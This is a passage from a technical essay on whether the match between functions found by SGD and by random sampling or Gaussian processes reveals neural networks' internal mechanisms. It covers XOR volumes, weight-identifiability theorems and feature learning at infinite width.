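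Replacing the uniform distribution with identical bell curves hardly changes this. The commenter who calculated the gate volumes noted that a cube, compared with a sphere, gives extra weight to directions near its corners, whereas bell curves treat all directions alike. AND becomes rarer, but so does "a and not b", which falls from 4.17 to 3.55 per cent. The share of OR-and-not-AND networks drops from 33.3 to 32.6 per cent.

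The range of the biases matters much more. If each bias is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and the range of the weights stays the same, the volumes of AND, OR and "a and not b" are 1/192, 14/192 and 11/192, and the ratio becomes 14 × 1 to 11 × 11. OR-and-not-AND networks then make up 14/135 of XOR's volume, or about 10 per cent instead of 33. XOR's volume changes less, from about 1 in 1,317 to 1 in 708. Two random samplers that differ only in the range of their biases would thus produce XOR at frequencies within a factor of two of each other, a small gap on the logarithmic plots in the sampling experiments. But the share of XOR networks that use OR-and-not-AND would be more than three times as large in one sampler as in the other.

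In the main experiment, the networks trained with SGD started with biases of zero, while the Gaussian process assumed biases with a small random spread. This difference had no obvious effect on the function frequencies, but the XOR example shows that it could still have affected the mechanisms.

More general work also suggests that random sampling favours some mechanisms over others. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) places ordinary programs for Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, inside a smooth space of "noisy" programs, and relates a program's internal structure to the geometry of the likelihood around it. Two algorithms that make the same predictions can have different geometry, so a Bayesian posterior can favour one over the other. Murfet and Troiani present this as a challenge to a purely functional view of inference. The result concerns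 Q(m|f), each mechanism's share under random sampling, and it involves Turing machines rather than trained networks. It doesn't show whether SGD has the same bias.

### The limits of larger test sets

A larger test set distinguishes more functions, which narrows the range of mechanisms that could produce each one. But it also makes each function rarer, until no function appears more than once among the sampled networks.

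Suppose any two trained networks disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, independently for each input. The chance that they agree on n inputs is 0.99^n. A million training runs contain about 5 × 10^11 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with identical labels on all n inputs is about 5 × 10^11 × 0.99^n.

| Test inputs | Chance that two runs agree on all of them | Expected identical pairs in a million runs |
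|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 2.2 × 10^7 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 × 10^-9 | about 930 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^-44 | about 10^-32 |

With 100 inputs, the two networks would count as the same function more than a third of the time, even though they would disagree on about 100 of 10,000 images. With 10,000 inputs, they would agree on everything only about 2 times in 10^44. Nearly every run would then produce a different function, so there would be no frequencies to compare. In this example, a million runs would stop giving comparable frequencies somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 inputs. If networks disagree more on some inputs than on others, as they do on MNIST, the chance of complete agreement is even lower for the same average rate of disagreement.

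Multiplying the error rates on single images gives good estimates for larger test sets only if errors on different images are nearly independent. Differences in mechanism between runs could make them dependent. If some runs learn a mechanism that often misclassifies slanted digits and others learn one that often misclassifies faint digits, a run that gets one slanted digit wrong is more likely to get others wrong. Multiplying the single-image rates would miss this pattern, because the rates average over both groups of runs.

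Researchers could compare simpler quantities on a large test set, such as how often two SGD networks disagree and how often an SGD network disagrees with a sampled one. By the data-processing inequality, a difference between these rates would prove that SGD and sampling differ in mechanism. Equal rates would leave the question open, and for XOR, even knowing every output would not settle it.

### What the match rules out

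The function-level match does limit how often SGD can find a given mechanism. SGD can't find a mechanism m more often than it finds the function f that m computes, so where P(f) is close to Q(f), the frequency with which random sampling finds f, P(m) can't be much larger than Q(f). SGD can therefore find m at most about 1/Q(m|f) times as often as random sampling does, where Q(m|f) is the share of random samples computing f that use m.

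For XOR, this limit is 3 for OR-and-not-AND networks and 1.5 for two-case networks. But if a mechanism makes up only a millionth of its function's volume, SGD could find it a million times as often as random sampling does, and the function probabilities would still match. Nothing limits how rarely SGD finds a mechanism. It could completely avoid one that makes up 99 per cent of a function's volume, as long as it found other mechanisms for the same function often enough.

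The match is much more informative about mechanisms that affect the tested labels. Suppose a tenth of the SGD runs had learned a mechanism that always misclassifies a certain test image, while random sampling gets this image wrong only once in a thousand draws. SGD's error rate on the image would be at least 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random sampling, and a million runs would clearly show the difference. In the main experiment, the two methods agreed fairly closely on the images with the highest error rates. This is good evidence that, compared with random sampling, SGD did not strongly favour some mechanisms over others that label those images differently.

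The near-independence of errors provides a little more evidence about mechanism. Suppose that half of a method's runs used a mechanism with an independent 40 per cent chance of error on each of five images, and the other half used one that never failed on them. Each image would have an error rate of 20 per cent, but all five errors would occur together in 0.5 per cent of runs, 16 times as often as the single-image rates predict. Mixtures like this would have been noticeable if their combined errors were common enough to count. With only two such images, the joint error rate would be just twice the predicted rate, which is easy to miss. A mixture of two mechanisms that make the same errors would be undetectable from the error rates.

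If each function had only one mechanism, the match in function probabilities would carry over completely to mechanisms, because the mechanism term would be zero. Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of network, the outputs on all possible inputs determine the weights, apart from trivial changes such as swapping units. But a function here is defined by only a hundred labels, which is far less information than the theorems require.

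## When the input-output function does determine the weights

Given the theorems by which a network's exact outputs determine its weights, one could object that the sampling experiments may leave the mechanism undetermined only because they recorded so little of each function.

### The trivial changes

Take a hidden layer that computes h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and passes W₂h + b₂ to the next layer. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units, and let D be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, which rescales them. The replacements

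W₁ → PDW₁, b₁ → PDb₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹P⁻¹

leave the network's output unchanged for every input, because the hidden values change from h to PDh and W₂D⁻¹P⁻¹PDh = W₂h.

Tanh units respond along an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Rescaling changes their output, but flipping signs does not change the layer's output, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the entries of D can only be 1 or −1. A tanh layer with m units has m! × 2^m equivalent settings (48 for three units), while a ReLU layer has infinitely many. Theorems that a function determines the weights hold only up to these changes.

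### Reading hidden units from kinks

A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units shows how outputs can reveal weights. Its function is

f(x) = c + Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ)

and its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Unit i switches on or off at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, which puts a kink there. If wᵢ is positive, the unit switches on as x increases and adds vᵢwᵢ to the slope. If wᵢ is negative, the unit switches off, which removes vᵢwᵢ. Either way, the slope rises by vᵢ|wᵢ|, the strength of the kink.

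The slope at the far left usually determines on which side of its kink each unit is active, which the kinks alone don't determine. The units active at the far left are the ones with negative wᵢ, and the slope there is minus the sum of their strengths. Suppose the slope is −3 up to x = −1, then 0 up to x = 1, and 2 from there on. The kinks have strengths 3 and 2. The far-left slope would be 0 if neither unit were active there, −3 if only the first were, −2 if only the second were, and −5 if both were. It is −3, so only the first is active there, and f(x) = c + 3 ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

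The method fails if two sets of units have the same total strength. Consider a ramp that is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Its kinks have strengths 1 and −1, and its far-left slope of 0 fits both "neither unit is active" and "both are". Both answers give a working network:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

Both hidden units output zero for inputs below 0 in the left network, and for inputs above 1 in the right network. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units can't turn one network into the other, and no smaller network computes the ramp. But this ambiguity requires an exact coincidence between the weights, which has probability zero when weights are drawn at random.

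When a single-layer network has more than one input, each unit's kink lies along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and the unit's incoming weight vector is perpendicular to it. In deeper networks, the kinks of later units bend where they cross the kinks of earlier ones, and these bends can be used to work out the order of the layers and the weights that connect them. Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*, used this geometry to build an algorithm that recovers a network's weights from its outputs on inputs the algorithm selects. It worked on trained and untrained networks.

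### The uniqueness theorems

The earliest of the main theorems is for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is irreducible if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This requires every hidden unit to vary with the input and affect the output, and no two units to have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible networks with the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) points out in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that almost all settings of the weights are irreducible.

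Charles Fefferman proved a similar theorem for tanh networks of any depth in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Here the function determines even the number of layers and units. The theorem compares two networks that both meet some technical conditions, which Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, set out:

- No weight is zero.
- The biases within a layer are non-zero and differ in absolute value.
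- The ratio between two units' weights from the same earlier unit is not a fraction with a small denominator.

Weights and biases drawn from bell curves meet all three conditions with probability 1. The proof uses complex inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced along a line, and their spacing and position give the unit's weight and bias, up to sign. The poles of each later layer's units cluster around those of the layer before, so the depth of the nesting gives the number of layers. A tanh network is an analytic function, so its values on any open region of inputs, however small, determine its values everywhere else. Exact outputs on such a region are therefore enough to determine the poles.

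The results for deep ReLU networks are weaker. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose exact outputs on an open region determine its weights, among generic networks of the same architecture. ("Generic" excludes exact coincidences like the one behind the ramp.) This proves that such networks exist, but not that every network is one. The theorem also doesn't apply to the main sampling experiment, whose network widens from 784 input pixels to 1,024 hidden units.

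Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed the restriction on widths. They proved that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the function determines the weights throughout some open region of parameter space. Any ordinary initialisation has a positive probability of drawing weights from that region, but they list the region's size as an open question.

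### Where the complete function is not enough

Reducible tanh networks are the simplest case in which the input-output function doesn't determine the weights. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights, and duplicate units can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion, without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts showed that all the weight settings equivalent to a reducible network form one connected set. When most of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two of these settings.

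These failures do little to weaken the objection, because merging duplicate units and deleting idle ones leaves an irreducible network, which is unique by Sussmann's theorem. The complete function of a tanh network with one hidden layer therefore determines its mechanism, provided that duplicates count as one unit.

Deep ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights beyond reordering and rescaling that leave the function the same (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*). One source of these in a network with two hidden layers is a first-layer unit whose kink doesn't appear in the output because every second-layer unit is inactive all along it. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out every equivalent setting of the weights for generic members of one class of these networks.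 They also built networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has unique weights up to reordering and rescaling, but the whole network does not.

Weights can also fail to be unique when two units in the last hidden layer never switch off. Such units behave like part of a linear network, so their weights can change without changing the function, just as the factors of a matrix product can change without changing the product. Grillo and Montúfar used this to construct networks with at least two outputs that have no spare units and still lack unique weights. These networks also fill a region of positive volume. Changing the weights in this way mixes the two units, so whether it changes the mechanism depends on whether combinations of units count as parts.

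A third example from Grillo and Montúfar is harder to explain away. Let f(a, b) be minus the smaller of b and a − b − 1, or 0 if either is negative. Here are two networks that compute it for all real a and b:

- The first has hidden units p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b), and outputs ReLU(p − 2q − 1) − ReLU(p − q − 1).
- The second has hidden units r = ReLU(b + 1) and s = ReLU(2b − a + 1), and outputs −ReLU(r − s − 1).

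Holding either p or q at zero makes the first network output 0 everywhere. Holding s at zero makes the second network output −ReLU(b). The mechanisms therefore differ under intervention, although the networks give the same output for every input. Like the ramp, this example needs exact coincidences, so random sampling would almost never produce these weights.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are in small, randomly initialised ReLU networks. The chance that a network had none fell towards 0 as they added layers, and rose towards 1 as they increased the width and the number of inputs. This suggests that the complete function usually determines the weights of a wide, shallow network, but usually not those of a deep, narrow one.

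### How far the experiments are from the theorems

The main sampling run met some of the theorems' conditions and missed others by a long way.

| What the theorems require | The main run |
|---|---|
| A known architecture | Every trained network had the same layers |
| Generic weights | Likely after training from a random start, though nobody checked |
| Outputs throughout an open region of inputs | Outputs on 10,000 training images and 100 test images |
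| Exact real-valued outputs | Only the sign of each output |

The network was also much larger than the task required, but that alone doesn't make it reducible. Irreducibility depends on the exact function that the network computes. Even a unit with a tiny effect leaves a kink in that function, but approximate outputs may not reveal it. For example, 10 ReLU(x) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.001) uses two units with large weights but never exceeds 0.01.

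Testing finitely many inputs cannot fully determine a system's behavior if there is no limit on the system's size. Edward Moore proved this in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, for machines that move between a finite number of internal states as they receive input symbols. For any finite experiment on such a machine, another machine would give the same results but differ in some later test. It could copy the first machine for as many steps as the experiment lasted and then do something else.

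ReLU networks allow the same trick. If u is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, the three units in

ReLU(u + δ) − 2 ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − δ)

add up to a narrow ridge that is zero unless u lies between −δ and δ. Adding the ridge where no tested image falls changes the function without changing any recorded output.

Moore also showed that a long enough finite experiment identifies a machine, apart from the names of its states, if the tester knows how many states it has, none of them is redundant, and every state can be reached from every other. Fixing a neural network's architecture is similar to knowing the number of states. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) derived conditions under which a ReLU network's exact outputs on finitely many inputs determine its weights locally, meaning that the only nearby weights that give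 the same outputs are rescalings of the originals.

But the number of inputs has to be large. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can alter a network's function is at most its parameter count minus its hidden-unit count, and that some choices of weights reach this maximum. The main run's network had 1,854,465 parameters and 2,048 hidden units, so the maximum is 1,852,417 directions. Each exact output supplies at most one equation, so exact outputs on all 10,100 images would leave at least 1,842,317 of these directions free. Exact outputs on the whole MNIST collection of 70,000 images would still leave about 1.78 million.

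The experiments recorded only labels, which give no equations for the weights. As long as no raw output is exactly zero, every sufficiently small change to the weights leaves all the labels the same. The uniqueness theorems therefore can't rule out variation in the mechanism. The number of free directions doesn't show that mechanisms do vary, though, because most of these small changes would barely affect the mechanism. Grillo and Montúfar list uniqueness from finite data as a question their work leaves open.

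For the main run's architecture, nearly all of the gap between function and mechanism probably comes from testing so few inputs and keeping only the labels. The network had two hidden layers, both wide, and a first-layer kink could stay hidden only if all 1,024 second-layer units were inactive along it. Training might push the weights towards hidden symmetries, but no one seems to have measured this. More of the gap would remain for deep, narrow networks. It would also remain for discrete inputs, such as text or the binary inputs in the XOR example, because the possible inputs then contain no open region.

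However, recording complete functions would not justify the inference from functions to mechanisms. A string of 100 labels has positive volume because whole regions of parameter space produce it, but a complete function that determines its weights has zero volume because only one setting of the weights and its trivial variants compute it. Comparing how SGD and random sampling distribute their complete functions would then mean comparing how they distribute their weights. The claim that those distributions match would be a claim about weights, which the experiments did not test.

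## The Gaussian process stand-in and learned features

The random sampler in the main experiment was a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), so it had no weights to compare with those of the SGD-trained networks. One critic argued that SGD must work differently from random sampling, because only SGD can learn features. Here, a feature is something useful in the data that a hidden unit has learned to respond to, such as a curve or a car.

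### From wide networks to a fixed kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and random parameters. Its raw output on an input x is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i, vᵢ is the weight out of it, and φ is the activation function, such as ReLU. Suppose each vᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. The N terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a bell curve as N grows. The outputs on several inputs likewise approach a joint Gaussian distribution. All that remains of the architecture is the covariance between the outputs on two inputs, which is the kernel:

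k(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

The kernel measures how similarly random hidden units respond to x and x′ on average. In a finite network, the same average over the N actual units varies from draw to draw by roughly 1/√N, or about 3 per cent for 1,024 units. At infinite width it doesn't vary. In deeper networks, each layer's kernel determines the next layer's. Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in 1996, and later work extended it to deep, convolutional and attention networks. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) recount this history in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*.

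Predicting a label takes only the standard formulas for Gaussian distributions. Let K be the table of kernel values between training inputs, y the list of training targets and σ² the allowed noise. The raw output on a new input x then has

mean k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

where k(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Suppose there is one training image, with target 1, and one test image. Each image has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the value between them is 0.8, and the noise is negligible. The test output then has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. It is positive with probability 91 per cent. If the training target were −1, the mean would be −0.8, but the kernel and the variance would be the same. The targets never affect how similar the process takes two images to be.

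Hron and colleagues proved that as networks get wider, their exact posterior converges to that of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). They tested this with rejection sampling on a small problem with one-dimensional inputs. For each of four widths between 1 and 1,000, they drew two million networks with three hidden layers and kept between 3,187 and 8,596 of them. The widest networks' predictions were indistinguishable from the NNGP's and clearly different from those of the neural tangent kernel. So the NNGP is a sound stand-in for the outputs of randomly sampled networks if they are wide enough.

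### A predictor without hidden units

The kernel is an average over infinitely many hidden units, and many different hidden layers have the same average. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) provides a simple case. In one network, each of two classes activates a single unit and all other units stay silent. In another, each class activates half of the units. The kernels are the same up to a scaling factor. But holding one active unit at zero removes the first network's response to a whole class, while it barely changes the response of a large network of the second kind. Even if someone had found that trained networks and the NNGP had matching kernels, their mechanisms could still differ at the level of single units.

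The Oxford group doesn't claim that the NNGP learns features. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues define feature learning by the correlations between a hidden layer's outputs on different inputs. If these correlations stay fixed during training, as they do at infinite width, the network has learned no features. In finite networks they change. Mingard and colleagues argue that this change is unlikely to be the main reason networks generalise, since kernel methods could also memorise the training data and yet generalise well. This is a reasonable argument about test accuracy, but it doesn't support conclusions about hidden layers.

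Another consequence of the fixed kernel is that the infinite-width posterior treats a network's outputs as completely independent, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out. Training an NNGP to recognise dogs doesn't help it recognise cats, whereas a network with shared hidden units could use the same features for both. The main sampling experiment had only one output, so it could not show this difference.

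### The exchange between interstice and Mingard

Mingard and a user called interstice argued about features in the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. Interstice said that a network trained by SGD can develop a single unit that detects cars, whereas an NNGP would have to imitate that unit with a huge combination of random features and would probably generalise worse as a result. Interstice admitted that the claim about generalisation was somewhat conjectural, but doubted that the match between SGD and random sampling would hold on harder tasks.

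Mingard first replied that the group used the Gaussian process only to calculate the volumes of functions near the initialisation. If so, the process's inability to learn features does not undermine its function-level match with SGD, but that match is also no evidence about features.

In a second reply, Mingard described initialising a network at random, freezing every layer except the last, and sampling the last layer until the network fits the training data. Mingard said that this gives, in expectation, "precisely the same posterior distribution" over functions as sampling all the layers, for both finite and infinite networks. If so, a network that samples functions by volume would gain no accuracy from learning features. Mingard concluded that learned features matter because they let a narrow network fit the data at all. Images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, have about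 200,000 input values, while the layers of a typical network are at least a hundred times narrower. A frozen random layer of that width might not contain enough information for the last layer to fit the data.

Interstice answered with three ways to fit a function that a thin random network can't fit by changing its last layer alone:

- widen the network until sampling the last layer is enough
- keep the width and resample all the layers
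- keep the width and train with SGD

Interstice saw no reason why all three should prefer the same functions. The three also seemed to differ in what they could transfer to a new task, since features learned for one task can help with another. A third participant pointed out that transfer doesn't strictly require learned features, because an NNGP's posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next.

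By the end, Mingard agreed that the NNGP "has thrown away all information about the weights", but thought that a very wide sampled network might still have hidden layers that differ from random ones. Interstice expected a proof that it would not, and later reported finding a paper with that result. Mingard also called the account of features a conjecture that would need a rigorous comparison between finite networks sampled at random and networks trained by SGD.

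### Testing the frozen-layer argument

Write θ₁ for the parameters of the hidden layers, and let P(S|θ₁) be the probability that a random last layer fits the training set S when the hidden layers are θ₁. Sampling the last layer until it fits gives function f with probability P(f,S|θ₁)/P(S|θ₁). Repeating this with many frozen hidden layers gives the average of that ratio:

E[P(f,S|θ₁)/P(S|θ₁)]

The true posterior is the ratio of the averages:

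P_B(f|S) = E[P(f,S|θ₁)] / E[P(S|θ₁)]

These are generally different. Suppose half of all random hidden layers are of type A and half are of type B. With type A, one in 10 random last layers fits the training data, and every network that fits computes f. With type B, one in 1,000 fits, and every network that fits computes g. If we draw the hidden layers once and resample only the last layer until the network fits, we get f and g half the time each. If we redraw all the layers after every failure, type A succeeds a hundred times as often as type B, so f has a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

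Mingard noted that frozen layers that can't fit the data at all drop out. But that covers only the case where P(S|θ₁) is zero. Layers that fit rarely also need less weight than layers that fit often, and freezing gives them equal weight. For hidden layers that can fit, the error is

P_B(f|S) − E[P(f|S,θ₁)] = Cov(P(S|θ₁), P(f|S,θ₁)) / E[P(S|θ₁)]

where Cov is the covariance over random hidden layers. It vanishes if P(S|θ₁) is the same for all of them. It can also vanish by coincidence, but nothing guarantees that in a finite network.

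The example also shows how random sampling can learn features. Type A makes up half of the hidden layers under the prior and 99 per cent under the posterior. In general, the posterior probability of a hidden layer is its prior probability multiplied by P(S|θ₁) and divided by P(S). If P(S|θ₁) is the same for every hidden layer, the data don't change the distribution of hidden layers. The condition that makes the frozen-layer argument exact therefore also prevents the random sampler from learning features.

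Infinite width meets this condition. If the hidden layers are fixed and the last layer has Gaussian weights, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian, and the network's own kernel on those inputs gives their covariance. P(S|θ₁) therefore depends on θ₁ only through that kernel, which approaches a constant as the layers widen. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) made this precise for targets with Gaussian noise in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*. They left the hidden weights as drawn from the prior, and shifted and rescaled the last layer's weights to fit the data. The divergence between this distribution and the true posterior over all the weights goes to zero as the width grows. So Mingard's procedure is correct in the infinite-width limit, and interstice was right that the hidden layers learn nothing there.

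An earlier theorem is similar but much weaker. Hron and colleagues proved in 2020 that the posterior of almost any fixed, finite set of weights reverts to the prior as the network widens. This includes weights in the last layer, which has to carry everything the network has learned. Weights that look unchanged individually can still have changed collectively, because the change is spread across many units and the tiny movements add up to alter the output. Hron and colleagues also say that their theorem reveals little about finite networks.

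How wide a network must be depends on the number of training examples. When Hron and colleagues used their 2022 result to speed up sampling on CIFAR-10, sampling became ten times faster for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. A 20-layer convolutional network got the same speedup only when its last hidden layer had roughly as many units as there were training images, or more. Sampling speed is indirect evidence, but it suggests that the simple picture breaks down once the examples greatly outnumber the units.

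For deep linear networks, *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) calculates the average test error in two cases. In the first, which is Mingard's procedure, the hidden layers stay random and only the last layer is drawn from the posterior. In the second, which is full random sampling, all layers are drawn from the posterior. The two errors are identical to first order in the number of training examples per hidden unit, but differ at second order. A workshop version of the paper adds that, with one hidden layer, keeping that layer random never gives a lower error, and gives an equal error only with no data or at infinite width.

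Their formulas show how fast the gap grows with the number of training examples per hidden unit. For one hidden layer, noiseless labels and a prior whose scale matches the target's, freezing raises the average error by 0.6 per cent with one training example for every ten hidden units, and by 25 per cent with one for every two. With nine for every ten, which requires a hidden layer not much wider than the input, the error is about five times as large. All of these frozen layers can still fit the training data, so here learned features do more than make fitting possible. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't rigorous, though the results agreed well with simulations. It also assumes random Gaussian inputs, and real images might behave differently.

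### What random sampling does to hidden layers

Interstice had suggested that any feature learning by finite sampled networks would be "experimentally inaccessible". Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, measured it for some simple architectures. They argue that, in wide networks with a linear last layer, the hidden kernels move away from their infinite-width values by an amount proportional to 1/width, and that the training targets determine the direction. The general formula is a conjecture, but they worked it out in full for deep linear networks. When the posterior allows almost no training error, the average similarity between two inputs in hidden layer ℓ is approximately

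(1 − c) × similarity of the inputs + c × similarity of the targets

with c = ℓ × (number of outputs)/(width), after suitable scaling. The hidden layer moves a little way from grouping images that look alike towards grouping images with the same label, and later layers move further. The group checked this on 5,000 MNIST images, using gradient steps with added noise to sample from the posterior of a network with two hidden layers. The shifts shrank in proportion to 1/width, and the second layer's shift was twice the first's, as predicted.

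Random sampling of finite networks therefore does learn features, but only weakly if the layers are wide. For one output and a second hidden layer of 1,024 units, c would be about 0.002. But the formula assumes that the width grows while the number of examples stays fixed, so it is unreliable for a network with ten times as many training images as units per layer.

A different scaling makes the effect strong at any width. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky divided the sum over the last hidden layer by the width N instead of √N, and adjusted the prior and the noise to match. The hidden units then have to align with the task, because otherwise their contributions would average out to almost nothing. The samples still come from a Bayesian posterior, and the hidden layers are far from random even as N goes to infinity.

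How the units divide up the task depends on the activation function:

- In linear networks, every unit responds to every class, with varying strength.
- In networks with S-shaped activations, large groups of units share a code, such as "active for the first two classes, silent for the third".
- In ReLU networks, a few units each respond strongly to one class, and the rest carry little information about the task.

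In a simple two-class task, the kernels in the three cases were similar despite these differences. The choice of target numbers also changed how the typical hidden layer was organised, even when the task stayed the same. In one three-class task with S-shaped units, the target was 1 for the correct class and a smaller number for the others. When that smaller number was 0.1, there were units for each single class and each pair of classes. At 0.5, there were no single-class units, and some units responded to all three classes.

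This theory describes the typical hidden layer under random sampling, which the sampling experiments couldn't do. It doesn't show that SGD finds the same codes in ordinary training. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also found redundant or sparse codes when they trained without added noise, but only with regularisation that depends on the size of the dataset, which they believe is uncommon in practice.

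The linear networks learn strong features, but their average prediction is identical to the Gaussian process's. Their predictions hardly vary between samples, whereas the Gaussian process's vary considerably from one draw to the next. Comparing average predictions would therefore miss the features completely, but counting functions, as the Oxford group did, could reveal the difference in spread.

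### When SGD learns features

SGD can also work with or without learned features in the infinite-width limit, depending on the factor that scales the output, which is a sum over N hidden units. With the usual factor of 1/√N, changing each hidden value by about 1/√N in the helpful direction changes each of the N terms by about 1/N, so the output changes by about 1. In a layer of 10,000 units, the hidden values need to change by only about 0.01, so the network fits the data while its features stay almost fixed. This is known as lazy training. With a factor of 1/N, each hidden value has to change by about 1 to have the same effect, so the features have to change.

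In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) worked out which scalings of the initial weights and the learning rate lead to a fixed kernel as width goes to infinity, and which let the network learn features. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel, but they derived another under which SGD learns features in every layer. On a word-representation task and a task of learning from a few examples, infinitely wide networks with this scaling outperformed both the fixed-kernel limit and finite networks.

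Interstice relied on this result in the exchange to argue that SGD can learn features at infinite width and random sampling can't, so any features that finite sampled networks learn must arise in some other way. But Yang and Hu's networks use a different scaling from the one behind the NNGP, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky's posterior also learns features at infinite width once its scaling changes. Under the standard scaling, neither method learns features in the limit. The results therefore don't show that SGD has an ability that random sampling lacks. They leave open whether the two learn the same features under the same scaling, and the inference about mechanisms depends on that comparison.

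Even at a fixed width, the size of the initial weights can switch feature learning on or off. Blake Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved this for a family of simple networks and found the same transition in experiments with more complex ones. A single linear hidden unit shows why. Let the inputs be a and b, the incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and the outgoing weight v. Start with v = s, w₁ = s and w₂ = 0, and measure the output relative to its starting value, as theorists often do:

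f = v(w₁a + w₂b) − s²a

If the network is then trained to return b, any solution must satisfy vw₁ = s² and vw₂ = 1, so w₁/w₂ = s². If s = 10, the hidden unit ends up a hundred times more sensitive to a than to b. The direction of its weights has barely changed, and the fixed term cancels its response to a. If s = 0.1, the unit ends up a hundred times more sensitive to b than to a, making it a detector for b. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden units represent different things because their starting weights differed in scale.

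For ReLU networks, the same change of scale can have no effect on the random sampler, as in Peleg and Hein's LeNets. So we can't infer from a posterior over labels whether SGD learned features, because the scale that determines this may not affect the posterior.

### The networks in the main run

The trained networks may have learned few features themselves, which would help explain why a process with a fixed kernel matched them. There is some reason to think they learned few, since they had wide layers, a standard initialisation and an easy task, and training stopped as soon as they fitted the data. The spread of their results also resembled the Gaussian process's, whereas van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory would predict much less variation between networks with strong features. That theory concerns posterior samples, not SGD runs, so the similar spread is only modest support.

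Their hidden layers probably did change to some extent. If those layers had stayed frozen, SGD could have adjusted only the last layer's 1,025 parameters, which are generally too few to fit 10,000 target values exactly. SGD needed only the correct signs, which is easier, but it wasn't guaranteed to find them with random hidden layers. By Mingard's own reasoning, a network like this may be too narrow to fit the data without adapting its features. The adaptation could still be slight, because tiny changes to more than 1.8 million hidden-layer weights can have a large combined effect.

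If the features hardly changed, the match was between a fixed kernel and networks that behaved much like one, so it provides little evidence about networks that do learn features, such as the ResNet18 in Mingard's thesis. If the features changed a lot, SGD reached functions at nearly the same rates as the NNGP but with quite different hidden layers. That would be a direct counterexample to inferring mechanisms from function probabilities.

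Good performance by the NNGP also doesn't settle whether features mattered. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares learned features with those present at initialisation, and finds that which generalise better depends on the data. In its regression model, this depends on the strength of one dominant direction in the inputs and how well that direction lines up with the target. On an easy task, fixed features might do as well as learned ones, whether or not SGD had changed the network's features. Comparing the hidden-layer correlations before and after training would have shown how much the features changed in the main run, but the experiment kept only the labels.

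## Whether training also samples weights by volume

Only the training loss guides SGD through parameter space. Researchers use the test images only after training, to group the networks by the labels they predict. If each group's share of runs is still close to its share of the volume, the simplest explanation may be that training reaches any region of parameter space with probability roughly proportional to its volume. That would apply to regions where networks share a mechanism as well as to regions where they share labels.

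The best argument for inferring mechanisms from the sampling experiments depends on the claim that SGD draws the parameters themselves in proportion to their posterior probability.

### From label strings to parameters

A reviewer on LessWrong claimed that training also samples weights by volume, in response to *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, Skalse's summary of the Oxford group's work. The reviewer proposed a deliberately crude model in which parameters are drawn at random and trained, and the results follow the initial distribution restricted to parameters that fit the data. According to the review, the experiments show that trained parameters are "sampled roughly in proportion to their density in the prior". But the experiments did not save any parameters, so they did not test the model's prediction about them.

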